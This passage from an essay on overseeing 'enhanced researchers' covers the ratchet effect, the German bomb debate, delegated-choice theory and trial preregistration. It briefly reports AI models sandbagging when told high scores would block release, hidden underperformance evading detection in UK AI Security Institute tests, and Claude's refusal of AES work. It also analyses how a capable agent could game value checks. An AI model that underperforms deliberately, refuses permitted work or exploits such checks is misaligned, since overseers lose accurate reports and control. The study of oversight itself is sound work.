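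The cluster just under $1.25 should make any manager suspicious, since ability doesn't naturally stop at a round number. The slow jobs are much harder to interpret from the records, because a difficult job and one that workers have given up on both produce low output. Roy could tell them apart because he was working the drill himself, but an insider in a team of enhanced researchers would have to be enhanced too.

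### Do people always hold back when it pays?

Cardella and Depew measured deliberate low effort in a laboratory at Texas Tech University, where students did a simple task for two periods. One group earned a fixed piece rate and had no reason to hide their ability, so their output gave an estimate of what people could do. Others faced a lower rate in the second period if they produced too much in the first, and they clearly held back. Comparing the groups can show that some people held back, but not which ones.

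When the cut depended on a whole group's output, people mostly worked at full speed and left it to others to hold back. When group members could talk beforehand, they held back again. A small cohort of enhanced colleagues would presumably talk to each other a lot. Cardella and Depew also found that people who held back in the first period were less productive in the second, probably because they had practised less. So deliberate low effort can turn into some real inability, which makes the two even harder to tell apart.

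A much larger experiment found almost no holding back. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, persuaded a company to give some of the 1,294 new workers at its warehouse a bonus scheme in which working fast now would lead to harder targets later. Fully rational workers should have slowed by at least 5.5%, but these workers slowed by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second version, which ran for ten months with 1,447 workers, output fell by 1.0%. The workers did care about money, since output had risen by 12.5% when the company first introduced bonuses with fixed targets.

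Online experiments with workers from the same warehouse suggest that most of them hadn't noticed the incentive. Only 19% mentioned it when describing the best strategy under the company's scheme, compared with 44% under a simplified one. People also slowed down more under the simplified scheme. Those who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers responded more strongly to the incentive. The warehouse result is therefore little reassurance about enhanced researchers, who would be the most likely to spot the incentive.

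Economists disagree about whether competition reduces deliberate low effort. In Carmichael and Macleod's theory, holding back is inevitable in a competitive environment. But in the experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it.

Some AI systems have responded to a similar incentive. In 2025 tests by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, models sometimes answered badly on purpose after reading that a high score would stop their release, although the situations were contrived. Later that year, the UK's AI Security Institute had one team train some models to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. Extra training brought out the hidden ability but sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Claude's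 initial refusal to work on AES in 2026, by contrast, seems to have been an honest misjudgement.

### The bomb that Germany didn't build

Historians have argued for eighty years about whether Germany's wartime nuclear physicists held back on purpose. In September 1939 the German army recruited physicists to study the uses of nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, became their leading theorist. In June 1942, according to the online archive GHDI, the researchers told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the available resources. Speer funded the V-2 rocket instead, which cost about 2 billion marks. The uranium project received roughly 10 million marks in total and never produced a working reactor.

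The journalist Robert Jungk made the claim of deliberate delay famous in 1956, after interviewing Heisenberg and his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. In Jungk's version, the physicists conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. Books & Culture reports that Jungk later apologised for spreading a myth. In 1993 the writer Thomas Powers went further and argued that Heisenberg had single-handedly killed the project through a deliberate lack of zeal. HistoryNet quotes Powers as comparing the method to "a poison that leaves no trace", which, if true, would also explain why nobody could prove it. HistoryNet adds that few close students of the German programme believe Powers's claim.

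Historians can draw on transcripts of secretly recorded conversations among ten German scientists, whom the Allies held from July 1945 to January 1946 at Farm Hall, an English country house. Soon after the prisoners heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Weizsäcker suggested that they hadn't built a bomb because the physicists hadn't wanted to, on principle. According to extracts in the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts*, Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered fission, replied that he didn't believe this but was thankful they hadn't succeeded. Erich Bagge, another prisoner, called the claim absurd, at least as a description of everyone.

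The same evening Heisenberg tried to explain to Hahn how much uranium-235, the rare type of uranium that a bomb needs, the Americans must have used. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, go through his reasoning:

1. Each splitting atom releases two neutrons, which split two more atoms, so about 80 rounds of doubling are enough to split all the atoms in a kilogram.
2. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between one split and the next, in a random direction each time.
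3. After 80 random steps it will typically be 6 × √80, or about 54, centimetres from where it started, so the bomb needs a ball of uranium with that radius.

Heisenberg said that the ball would weigh about a ton, but it would actually weigh 13 tons. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. The mistake is in the third step. The ball needs only enough uranium for neutrons to split atoms faster than they escape through the surface, not room for all 80 steps. Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked it out because he hadn't believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Eight days later he outlined a proper calculation for his fellow prisoners.

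### Three explanations for a missing calculation

Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Allied mission to investigate the project, concluded that the Germans had failed because they misunderstood the physics. Bernstein and Cassidy largely agree. They see no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the calculation during the war, and find it absurd to suppose that he understood the bomb that night and hid this from Hahn. But Heisenberg's defenders can accept that the calculation was missing and attribute this to restraint rather than ignorance. Klaus Gottstein, for example, writes that Heisenberg had "refrained" from making it.

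Heisenberg very likely had the ability to work out the critical mass of an atomic bomb earlier than he did. He needed only about a week in captivity in August 1945, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, had got the essentials right in a few days in 1940. But his success in 1945 doesn't show why he hadn't tried earlier.

The critics have good evidence that the story about principles came later. In 1940 Weizsäcker volunteered an idea to the army for making a nuclear explosive from neptunium, a new element that reactors would produce. Max von Laue, a prisoner who had taken no part in the project, recalled in 1959 that the story developed in conversations at the table after Hiroshima. Weizsäcker led these, Heisenberg was mostly silent, and von Laue heard nobody raise an ethical point. Bagge later published extracts from his diary that he and a colleague had edited to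 support the story. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that in the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help separate uranium-235. But he wrote this the day after Hiroshima, so it shows only how he saw their efforts in hindsight.

A third explanation is that the German scientists thought a bomb wasn't worth trying to build. Mark Walker, the historian who doubts the graphite story, argues that officials and scientists expected the war to end before anyone could build one, and that the scientists didn't conspire to stop it. In his 2024 book he writes that whether they tried depends on what "try" means. The state never made the huge industrial effort required, but the scientists did as much as they could with what they had.

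Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, dispute the second half of this, arguing that the scientists "neither tried nor failed". An army report of February 1942 praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but its technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret papers, contained no work on it. German journals published some 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by members of the project, so they had time to spare. Heisenberg also blocked a plan to bring a particle accelerator from occupied Copenhagen to Germany, where it could have produced the first traces of plutonium. That looks like sabotage, but he may only have wanted to protect the institute of his old mentor Niels Bohr. Popp and colleagues conclude that "we will never know" why no one studied how a bomb would work.

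They do think Heisenberg was right about the uranium bomb. The American plants that separated uranium-235 cost about $1.2 billion and were using close to 1% of US electricity by the end of the war, and Germany couldn't have built anything similar under Allied bombing. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a large project had started by the middle of 1940. The discouraging advice that Speer received two years later was therefore sound. But a physicist determined to keep the bomb from Hitler could have given him the same advice, and Speer had no way of telling whether he was listening to one.

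### Why did the recordings settle nothing?

The source is part of the problem. The British reused the recording disks, so only transcripts survive, almost entirely in English translation and without any tone of voice. The transcribers kept what seemed useful to intelligence and summarised or dropped the rest. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes some indications that the prisoners knew about the microphones. The ten prisoners were also frightened and ashamed to varying degrees, and they contradicted each other and sometimes themselves, so anyone can find a quotation to support their view.

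According to Physics Today, the readers were also to blame, because they brought their existing views to the transcripts. Powers and the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, who considered Heisenberg morally equivalent to the worst of the Nazis, both found support for their views there. They debated in person in 2002, and neither changed his view much. That year Bohr's family released the drafts of an unsent letter in which Bohr rejected Heisenberg's account of their wartime meeting, but these changed no minds either.

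But impartial readers would have struggled as well. One would expect a small project, a missing calculation and no work on plutonium whether the physicists were reluctant, were confused, or thought the whole thing impractical. More documents of the same kind wouldn't help anyone tell these explanations apart, just as another hundred failures wouldn't help anyone tell deliberate low effort from a blind spot.

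Heisenberg's confusion on the first night is more useful, because some explanations make it more likely than others. It is strong evidence against the idea that he had secretly worked out the bomb and kept quiet, but not against the idea that he had preferred not to find out, like the prosecutor who avoided learning which of his defendants were innocent.

The Allies faced the same puzzle during the war. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, read a new German paper on uranium that seemed years out of date. Taken at face value, it meant that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance". Peierls had more evidence, because he spent the first years of the war reading what German physicists published. He saw no sign of a crash programme and was rightly reassured. His question was easier than the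 historians', since he only needed to know whether the Germans were making a serious effort, not why. He had also trained under many of the same teachers as the physicists he was judging, and was capable of doing their work himself.

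## How good can a rule for accepting or rejecting work be?

Unlike Peierls, an overseer of enhanced researchers couldn't do their work, and usually sees only what they submit. Suppose Anna and Boris hand in the same design for a water filter that lasts one year. It is the best design Anna found, but Boris also found one that lasts three years and kept quiet about it. Any test of the design, however rigorous, will give the same result for both, so an overseer who decides by testing has to treat them alike. Questions won't help either, since Boris can give every answer that Anna gives.

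But Anna can't submit a three-year filter, and this gives the overseer some leverage. Suppose the overseer announces in advance that they will accept only filters that last at least two years. The overseer still can't tell who is holding back, but Boris will now submit his better design, as long as he would rather have it accepted than have nothing accepted. However, the overseer will also reject Anna's filter, which was worth having.

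### Why refuse work that is worth having?

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies acceptance rules of this kind. Someone chooses a project on behalf of an overseer, who can verify the chosen project but doesn't know what else was available. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in an earlier draft that they started from a question about company mergers.

Suppose a competition authority cares about the total gain to firms and their customers, and a firm has two possible mergers. The first raises the firm's profits by £10 million and costs customers £4 million, a total gain of £6 million. The second gives the firm and its customers £5 million each, a total gain of £10 million. If the authority approves every merger with a positive total, the firm proposes the first. If it approves only mergers that don't harm customers, the firm has to propose the second.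 The stricter rule therefore produces a larger total gain, which is what the authority cares about. But if the first merger were the only one possible, the stricter rule would block a gain of £6 million.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that whenever the researcher sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule refuses some that the overseer would be glad to have. Refusing a project that is barely worth having costs almost nothing, and it may push the researcher into submitting a much better one. The rule should also be tougher on projects the researcher likes more, and usually when more projects are available. In one of their examples, a project's value to the overseer is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and its value to the researcher, y, anything from 0 to 1. If μ projects are available on average, the overseer should demand a value of at least

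μy / (4 + μy)

For the projects the researcher likes best, this minimum is 0.33 when there are two projects on average, 0.71 when there are ten, and 0.93 when there are fifty.

The overseer also has to stick to the rule. In the earlier example of winter electricity storage, pumped water cost 110 a unit, and a research team could bring batteries down to 84 or hydrogen down to 70. A ministry that promised to switch only for 75 or less would get hydrogen even from a team that preferred batteries, provided the team preferred hydrogen to pumped water. But if the team brings batteries at 84 and reports that hydrogen didn't work out, the ministry has to go on paying 110 to keep its promise. A team that prefers batteries and expects the ministry to give in will bring batteries.

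### Why the overseer can secure half

In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) ask how much an overseer loses by relying on a researcher with different aims. In their model, the researcher looks at n candidate results and submits one. Each candidate is worth x ≥ 0 to the overseer and y ≥ 0 to the researcher. If the overseer accepts nothing, both get zero. The candidates are independent random draws, but x and y can be related in any way, so the researcher may prefer the results that the overseer values least.

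They compare the outcome with the first best, F, which is the average value the overseer would get by looking at the same n candidates and picking the best. They prove that an overseer who accepts any result worth more than a well-chosen threshold t gets at least half of F on average, whatever the researcher wants. The probability that at least one candidate passes the threshold is p.

1. If any candidate passes, the researcher submits one that does, and it is worth at least t. This gives the overseer at least tp on average.
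2. The accepted result may be worth more than t. Call the amount by which a candidate exceeds t its surplus, counting zero if it doesn't pass. When none of the other candidates passes, the researcher has no alternative to this one, so the overseer gets its surplus. The others all fail with a probability of at least 1 − p, whatever this candidate is worth. Adding up over all the candidates, the overseer gets at least 1 − p times the average sum of the surpluses.
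3. The best candidate can't be worth more than t plus the sum of all the surpluses, so that sum is at least F − t on average.
4. In total, the overseer gets at least tp + (1 − p)(F − t).

If the overseer picks t so that p is 1/2, this comes to t/2 + F/2 − t/2, which is F/2. (When many candidates have exactly the same value, there may be no such t. The overseer then uses the median value of the best candidate, and either accepting or refusing results worth exactly that much is enough to secure half.)

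The only fact the proof uses about the researcher is that he submits something that passes if he can, so the overseer doesn't need to know y. More elaborate procedures, with interviews or several rounds of proposals, can't improve on the best simple rule. Any such procedure has a set of possible results, and the researcher will steer it towards his favourite among those he has found. The overseer would do equally well by announcing that set and letting him submit one.

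Kleinberg and Kleinberg took the mathematics from a gambling problem. A gambler sees prizes one at a time and has to take or leave each, while a prophet knows them all in advance. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold wins at least half as much as the prophet on average. A researcher who submits his favourite passing candidate makes the same choice that gambler would if the candidates appeared in the researcher's order of preference.

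No rule can guarantee more than half of the first best in every case. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidates. Nearly all are worth 1, but there is a 1% chance that they include a breakthrough worth 100, and the researcher prefers to submit ordinary results. The first best, which is the expected value of the best candidate, is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or 1.99. An overseer who accepts anything gets 1. An overseer who insists on a breakthrough gets 100 with a 1% chance, which also averages 1. Accepting only a few of the ordinary results adds almost nothing. This case is awkward for the proposal to rely on enhanced researchers, because people want them mainly for their breakthroughs.

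If the researcher's tastes are unrelated to what the overseer values, the guarantee from a threshold improves to about 63% of the first best. If the overseer can also see how much the researcher likes each result, and sets a higher threshold for results the researcher likes more, the guarantee rises to almost 75% when there are many candidates.

### A worked example with ten candidates

Many cases are much more favorable than the breakthrough case. Suppose the researcher has ten candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The best of the ten is worth 10/11 on average, so the first best is about 0.91.

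If the researcher's tastes are unrelated to x, he in effect submits a passing candidate at random. Something passes with probability 1 − t¹⁰, and a passing candidate is worth (1 + t)/2 on average, so the overseer gets

(1 − t¹⁰)(1 + t) / 2

A researcher with opposed tastes, who still wants something accepted, submits the least valuable candidate that passes. The overseer then gets

t + 1/11 − t¹⁰ − t¹¹/11

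| Threshold | Chance that nothing passes | Overseer's average, unrelated tastes | Overseer's average, opposed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.725 | 4% | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.77 | 7% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.933 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The best threshold is about 0.725 for unrelated tastes and 0.77 for opposed ones. The overseer can use 0.77 without knowing the researcher's aims, because the worst that a researcher who wants something accepted can do is submit the least valuable candidate that passes. The overseer then gets at least 0.78, or 86% of the first best. If the researcher wants exactly what the overseer wants, however, the rule lowers the average from 0.91 to 0.86.

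The last row uses the threshold from the proof, which does badly here because it has to work for every possible spread of values, including ones with rare breakthroughs.

The rule works even better with more candidates. With 100, a threshold of 0.955 secures about 0.955 out of a possible 0.99, even if the researcher's preferences oppose the overseer's. On these figures, an overseer should welcome a more productive researcher and care little about what he wants, but the rule depends on four conditions. To set and apply the threshold, the overseer must know how many candidates there were, know roughly how good such candidates tend to be, and be able to measure the value of the one submitted. The researcher must also prefer having work accepted to submitting nothing. Enhancement makes all four conditions harder to rely on.

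### When the number of candidates is uncertain

An overseer who knew that the researcher had exactly ten candidates, and who could easily test them all, would not need a threshold. The overseer could demand all ten and pick the best. Armstrong and Vickers point out that this fails if the number is uncertain or if the researcher can pad the list with artificial candidates. For example, Boris could add a copy of his one-year filter with a slightly worse seal.

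A threshold depends on the number too. If the overseer sets 0.77 for a researcher who actually has 1,000 candidates, and his tastes are opposed, the overseer gets about 0.77 when the first best is 0.999. The loss is modest only because no candidate can be worth more than 1. Suppose instead that the best candidate is worth as much as the number of candidates the researcher has:

| Number of candidates | Probability | Value of the best |
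|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 100 | 9% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The first best is 9 + 9 + 9 + 10, or 37. Suppose also that a researcher with a more valuable result always also has the less valuable ones in the table, and prefers to submit those. An overseer who accepts anything worth 10 or more always gets 10. One who demands 100 gets it 10% of the time, for an average of 10, and demanding 1,000 or 10,000 also averages 10. Each further row of this kind would raise the first best by 9 without raising what the overseer can get. The overseer loses this much despite knowing the exact probability of each number.

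*Predict and Match* (Alijani, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result about a seller who faces a stream of buyers and doesn't know when an item will perish. The seller can do arbitrarily worse than someone who knows how long the item will last, but can still secure half as much if the item's chance of perishing never falls over time. *IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon* (Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona, 2024) extends this to many more cases, including those where the number of offers is rarely far from its average. For a researcher with unrelated tastes, its rule sets the threshold so that one candidate in μ passes, where μ is the average number of candidates.

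So the overseer can cope with a researcher who has between eight and twelve candidates. A researcher who may have ten or 10,000 is much harder to cope with, and people who have never worked with enhanced researchers could easily be that unsure. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how much the researcher searched matters more than knowing how much he likes the result. This is a problem for overseers who, as with sandbagging, can't tell how much a researcher could have done.

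### When nobody knows how good the candidates could be

An overseer who sets a threshold of 0.77 when candidates are worth between 0 and 0.5 will get nothing. If candidates are worth between 0 and 100, a researcher with opposed tastes and ten candidates will supply work worth about 10 out of a possible 91. Any fixed threshold can be too high or too low by any factor. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* that no rule for a single researcher can guarantee a fixed share of the first best without some knowledge of the distribution.

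The overseer doesn't need to know much, though. Aviad Rubinstein and two colleagues proved in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (2019) that the gambler can still secure half after seeing one sample from each source of prizes. An overseer who has seen ten earlier candidates of the same kind can use the best of them as the threshold. The best of the new ten will beat it half the time, which is the p = 1/2 that the earlier proof requires.

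It is less clear where an overseer of enhanced researchers would find such samples. Results from ordinary researchers only show what ordinary people can find. The enhanced researcher's own earlier results would be more relevant, but he chose which ones to hand in, and if he expected them to set the standard, he had the same reason to hold back as a factory worker who expects a rate cut. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work in which the overseer learns the distribution through repeated dealings, even with a researcher who plans ahead. This requires many similar decisions, but people would probably want enhanced researchers for new kinds of problems. Competition can also replace some of this knowledge. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Shin, Rezaei and Hajiaghayi, 2023) studies rules for several researchers who compete to have their proposals accepted, some of which work without knowledge of the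 distribution.

The first best is also a limited benchmark, because it is only the best of the candidates the researcher looked at. The model treats these candidates as random draws, but real researchers choose where to look. If the storage team never works on hydrogen, its best candidate is a cheap battery, and the guarantee is met if the overseer secures at least half the battery's value. A threshold can correct this only if the overseer knows enough to set it where batteries fail and hydrogen passes.

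### A researcher who prefers to submit nothing

In the example, the researcher with opposed tastes still wanted something accepted. Suppose instead that he would rather submit nothing than a result worth more than 0.5 to the overseer. A threshold of 0.77 then yields nothing. The overseer's best threshold falls to about 0.32, and the average falls to 0.33. If the researcher would rather submit nothing than any result that helps the overseer, no acceptance rule achieves anything.

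Most researchers aren't like this, because they need accepted work to keep their jobs. An enhanced researcher might depend less on any single overseer, since other employers would want him and he could use some results himself. He could also be patient if he cared about something that wouldn't be decided for ten years.

Even a researcher who wants acceptance may pass up results the overseer would value if he finds them one at a time and has to submit each one immediately or lose it, because he is waiting for one that he likes more and that will still pass. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun et al., 2022) shows that in such cases the best rule may secure only about 1/n of what the overseer could get by searching in person, where n is the number of results to search through. This matters for work with a deadline, such as finding a flaw in a product before it goes on sale.

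A strict rule can also discourage researchers from searching for projects. In a version of Armstrong and Vickers's model where the researcher chooses how hard to search, the best rule sometimes accepts projects that slightly harm the overseer, because the chance of getting them accepted motivates the researcher to search.

### When the overseer can't measure value

So far, we have assumed that the overseer can measure x for the submitted result, but a correctness check doesn't measure x. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies an overseer who can forbid certain options in advance but can't verify how good the chosen one is.

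In their example, there are n options. Each has a 1/n chance of being worth 1 (strictly, slightly less) and is otherwise worth nothing. The researcher can see which are valuable, but he always prefers a higher-numbered option, whatever it is worth. Suppose the options are ten correct designs for a vaccine factory, and he prefers the later ones because they use a technology he wants to promote. The chance that at least one design is valuable is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, so the first best is about 0.65. The researcher picks the last design, which has a one in ten chance of being valuable, so the overseer gets 0.1 on average. Forbidding that design doesn't help, because he then picks the one before it, which is no more likely to be valuable.

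| Options | First best | Without a value check | With a value check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.63 |

Without a value check, the loss grows in proportion to n, so a more productive researcher can leave the overseer relatively worse off. With a value check, the overseer accepts only valuable designs and achieves the first-best outcome, even though the researcher's preferences haven't changed.

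An overseer who can't measure value may still know which options the researcher is biased towards. For example, a manager may know that staff like expensive equipment, and can set a budget. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that, if the options' values are independent, the best such limit secures at least a third of the value that the best possible list of permitted options would. But even the best list can be very poor, as the factory designs show. The guarantee can fail if the researcher has an outside alternative whose appeal the overseer can't predict, but only when some options have a tiny chance of being worth enormously more than the overseer can expect to get.

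Checking a result's value is often possible but expensive. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models a researcher who may misstate a result's value and an overseer who can pay to find out the truth. Suppose there are 100 designs, each with a 1% chance of being worth £10 million and otherwise worthless, and that inspecting one costs £1 million. An overseer working alone should choose a design without inspecting any, because a design is worth only £100,000 on average, less than the cost of an inspection. If a researcher points out a good design, one inspection confirms it and leaves the overseer with £9 million. But if an inspection costs £11 million, the overseer won't pay for it even when the design is certain to be good. The researcher can then name whichever design he likes, and the overseer is back to an average of £100,000.

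Hajiaghayi and colleagues find that if an overseer can consult the researcher for free, the better of two simple policies secures at least a third of what any procedure could achieve. One policy is to ask for a single proposal, inspect it and accept it if it is good enough. The other is to take the option with the highest expected value without inspecting anything. This result does not guarantee any fixed share of the first best, which ignores the cost of inspection.

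An imperfect value check becomes less reliable as the researcher becomes more capable. Suppose a check passes one worthless result in a hundred. The chance that at least one worthless candidate would pass is about 10% if the researcher has ten of them, and almost certain if he has 1,000. A researcher who wanted to submit a worthless result, and could predict the check's mistakes, would then nearly always have one available. A check that is accurate enough for ordinary researchers may therefore be useless against someone who can search through many more candidates and understands the check better than the people who run it.

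Results whose value appears only years later are the hardest to judge. Models of delegated choice often assume that the researcher reports value honestly, on the grounds that a lie would be discovered when people used the result, or would damage the researcher's reputation. Hajiaghayi and colleagues doubt this assumption for government policies and one-off dealings, and a long delay weakens it further. If the value of a result takes twenty years to become clear and a researcher submits one result a month, the overseer will have accepted or rejected 240 of them before learning whether the first was any good.

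An overseer who can't wait to see how valuable the work turns out to be will measure something sooner, as the cardiologists did when they counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths. The researcher can then submit whichever candidate does best on the early measure. The overseer could instead forecast the work's value, but for new kinds of work, the enhanced researcher may be the only person who can forecast it well. No one could have measured the prime number theorem's usefulness for making RSA keys until the 1970s, about eighty years after its proof. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first real test of a method for aligning a superintelligence to come when someone tries to build one, and by then it would be too late to reject the method.

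## Which arrangements beyond checking reduce the influence?

An acceptance rule applies only to finished work, and by then the researcher has chosen the problem, the method and what to leave out. Overseers can try to remove some of these choices earlier. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, psychology and economic theory, where people have faced the same difficulty with ordinary researchers.

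### Should overseers set the problems or draw lots?

In the storage example, a team has time to solve three of nine open problems. Solving all three problems for one technology saves the ministry 15 a unit with pumped water, 26 with batteries and 40 with hydrogen. A ministry that distrusts the team could draw lots, but the result depends heavily on which options are included in the draw.

| How the three problems are chosen | Average saving |
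|---|---|
| By a team that favours pumped water and takes one problem from each technology | 5 |
| By lot, from the nine problems | 12 |
| By a team that favours batteries | 26 |
| By lot, from the three technologies, taking all three problems of the winner | 27 |
| By a team that wants what the ministry wants | 40 |

Choosing among the nine problems by lottery is unbiased, but it does less than half as well as a team that favours batteries, because it usually scatters the work across technologies. Drawing a whole technology by lottery avoids this but does barely better than the battery team, so it's worth doing only if the ministry fears a team with a worse bias. If the team either shares the ministry's aims or favours batteries, the ministry should let it choose as long as the chance that it shares those aims is above 7%. If the team might favour pumped water instead of batteries, that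 chance must be above 63%.

The ministry could also pick a technology itself. If it knew nothing, it would save 27 on average, the same as the lottery, so anything its engineers know would improve on that. People therefore don't need to understand a field well to choose within it, provided the right option is on the list. NIST made such a choice when it asked for more analysis of HAWK's assumptions.

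Making the list is harder, because it can hold only questions that someone has already thought of. If the overseers ask the enhanced researcher to help, the researcher regains much of the influence that the lottery removed. Suppose batteries are one of three technologies on the list. A researcher who likes batteries could suggest listing lithium, sodium and zinc batteries separately. The suggestion contains nothing false, but it raises the chance of drawing a battery from one in three to three in five.

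When overseers set the problems, researchers also have more reason to hold back. Someone who would have avoided hydrogen must now work on it, and can fail on purpose. Overseers can reduce this incentive by letting researchers spend part of their time on problems they choose themselves, which also keeps some chance of discoveries that nobody would have listed. But researchers then decide again what to work on, and these are the choices overseers are least able to judge.

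### Does registering studies in advance work?

Medical researchers have tried another remedy, public registration, on a very large scale. Before a trial starts, they register its design, including the primary outcome, the one measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. Afterwards they have to report the result. Registration lets overseers see how many studies there were, which Weatherall and colleagues' policymakers could not.

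*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication, but none of the earlier 30.

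Kaplan and Irvin also found that some other measure of heart health had improved significantly in 12 of the 25 later trials. If the researchers had been free to present those measures as the main result, between 12 and 14 trials would have looked successful. That is about half, close to the 57% from before 2000.

The comparison behind this explanation has weaknesses. The later drugs may have been worse. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials used tougher comparators, and found that about 60% used a placebo in both periods. But five of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later ones. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. Still, researchers have little freedom in how they count deaths, so if the decline was real, registration can't easily explain it. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first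 funded before 2000, when the registry opened. Registration could have stopped those researchers from changing their chosen outcome at the end, but it came too late to affect their trial designs.

Other evidence suggests that registering trials reduces this influence. In Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer had paid. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Oostrom found that the advantage of manufacturer funding was significantly smaller after medical journals began to require registration, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that suspiciously many drug trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance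 had results just strong enough to count as statistically significant.

### Why a promise isn't enough

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports. Before anyone knows the result of a study, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study. In Scheel and colleagues' *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Some of the gap may come from psychologists using registered reports for ideas they already doubted. Even so, 96% is implausibly high if psychologists are testing hypotheses without already knowing the answers.

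Ordinary preregistration, where researchers post a plan and nobody commits to anything, has done much less. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 300 preregistered plans with the resulting papers and found that researchers often departed from their plans. They also matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging about 960 people against 537, but were no less likely to report significant results. Preregistration therefore didn't appear to prevent *p-hacking*, the practice of trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) likewise found no sign that preregistration alone helps, but it did find evidence of improvement when researchers also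 wrote down in advance exactly how they would analyse the data.

Somebody also has to compare the registered plan with the published paper. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 earlier studies that made this comparison. In the median study, 31% of trials had a primary outcome that differed between the registry and the journal. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* found almost the same rate, 33.4%, and larger reported effects in trials with a changed outcome. Both versions were public, so anyone could have spotted these changes.

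### Who makes researchers report?

Compliance with the duty to report is still poor. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under the US reporting law. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

Early compliance with Europe's newer law has been even worse. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner reports that of the first 234 trials whose results were due on the new European registry, researchers reported 116 on time and 20 late, and published no real results for the other 98. Regulators hadn't been checking what was in the files, and some researchers had uploaded documents that only looked like results. Bruckner's team found 47 documents that left out a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both, and in some cases couldn't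 tell whether the trial had recruited any patients.

In June, Health Action International (2026) and other health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency's board about the missing results. The agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) lists email reminders, better guidance, closer monitoring and a communication campaign. It doesn't mention fines, though it says member states are considering further measures of their own. Reporting laws seem to help even without penalties. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results in the registry for 46% of such trials, compared with 77% of trials covered by US reporting mandates.

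These trials involve hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients who know they took part, so they are far harder to hide than a simulation that an enhanced researcher ran overnight or a proof she found on a walk. An overseer could require all computing to go through a logged system, which would cost some money and reduce privacy, but could not log what a researcher works out in her head.

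She could also use this private work to decide what to register. If she runs 20 small pilot studies and registers the design that came out best, a fresh trial will usually expose a result that was only luck, but not a design that really favours one answer. The prosecutor's investigation would meet any registry's requirements, because he announced it in advance and reported every result. Registration therefore limits selective disclosure much more than it limits the choice of what to investigate. It may even shift influence from disclosure to that choice, since a researcher who must report everything has a reason not to run a study whose answer she fears.

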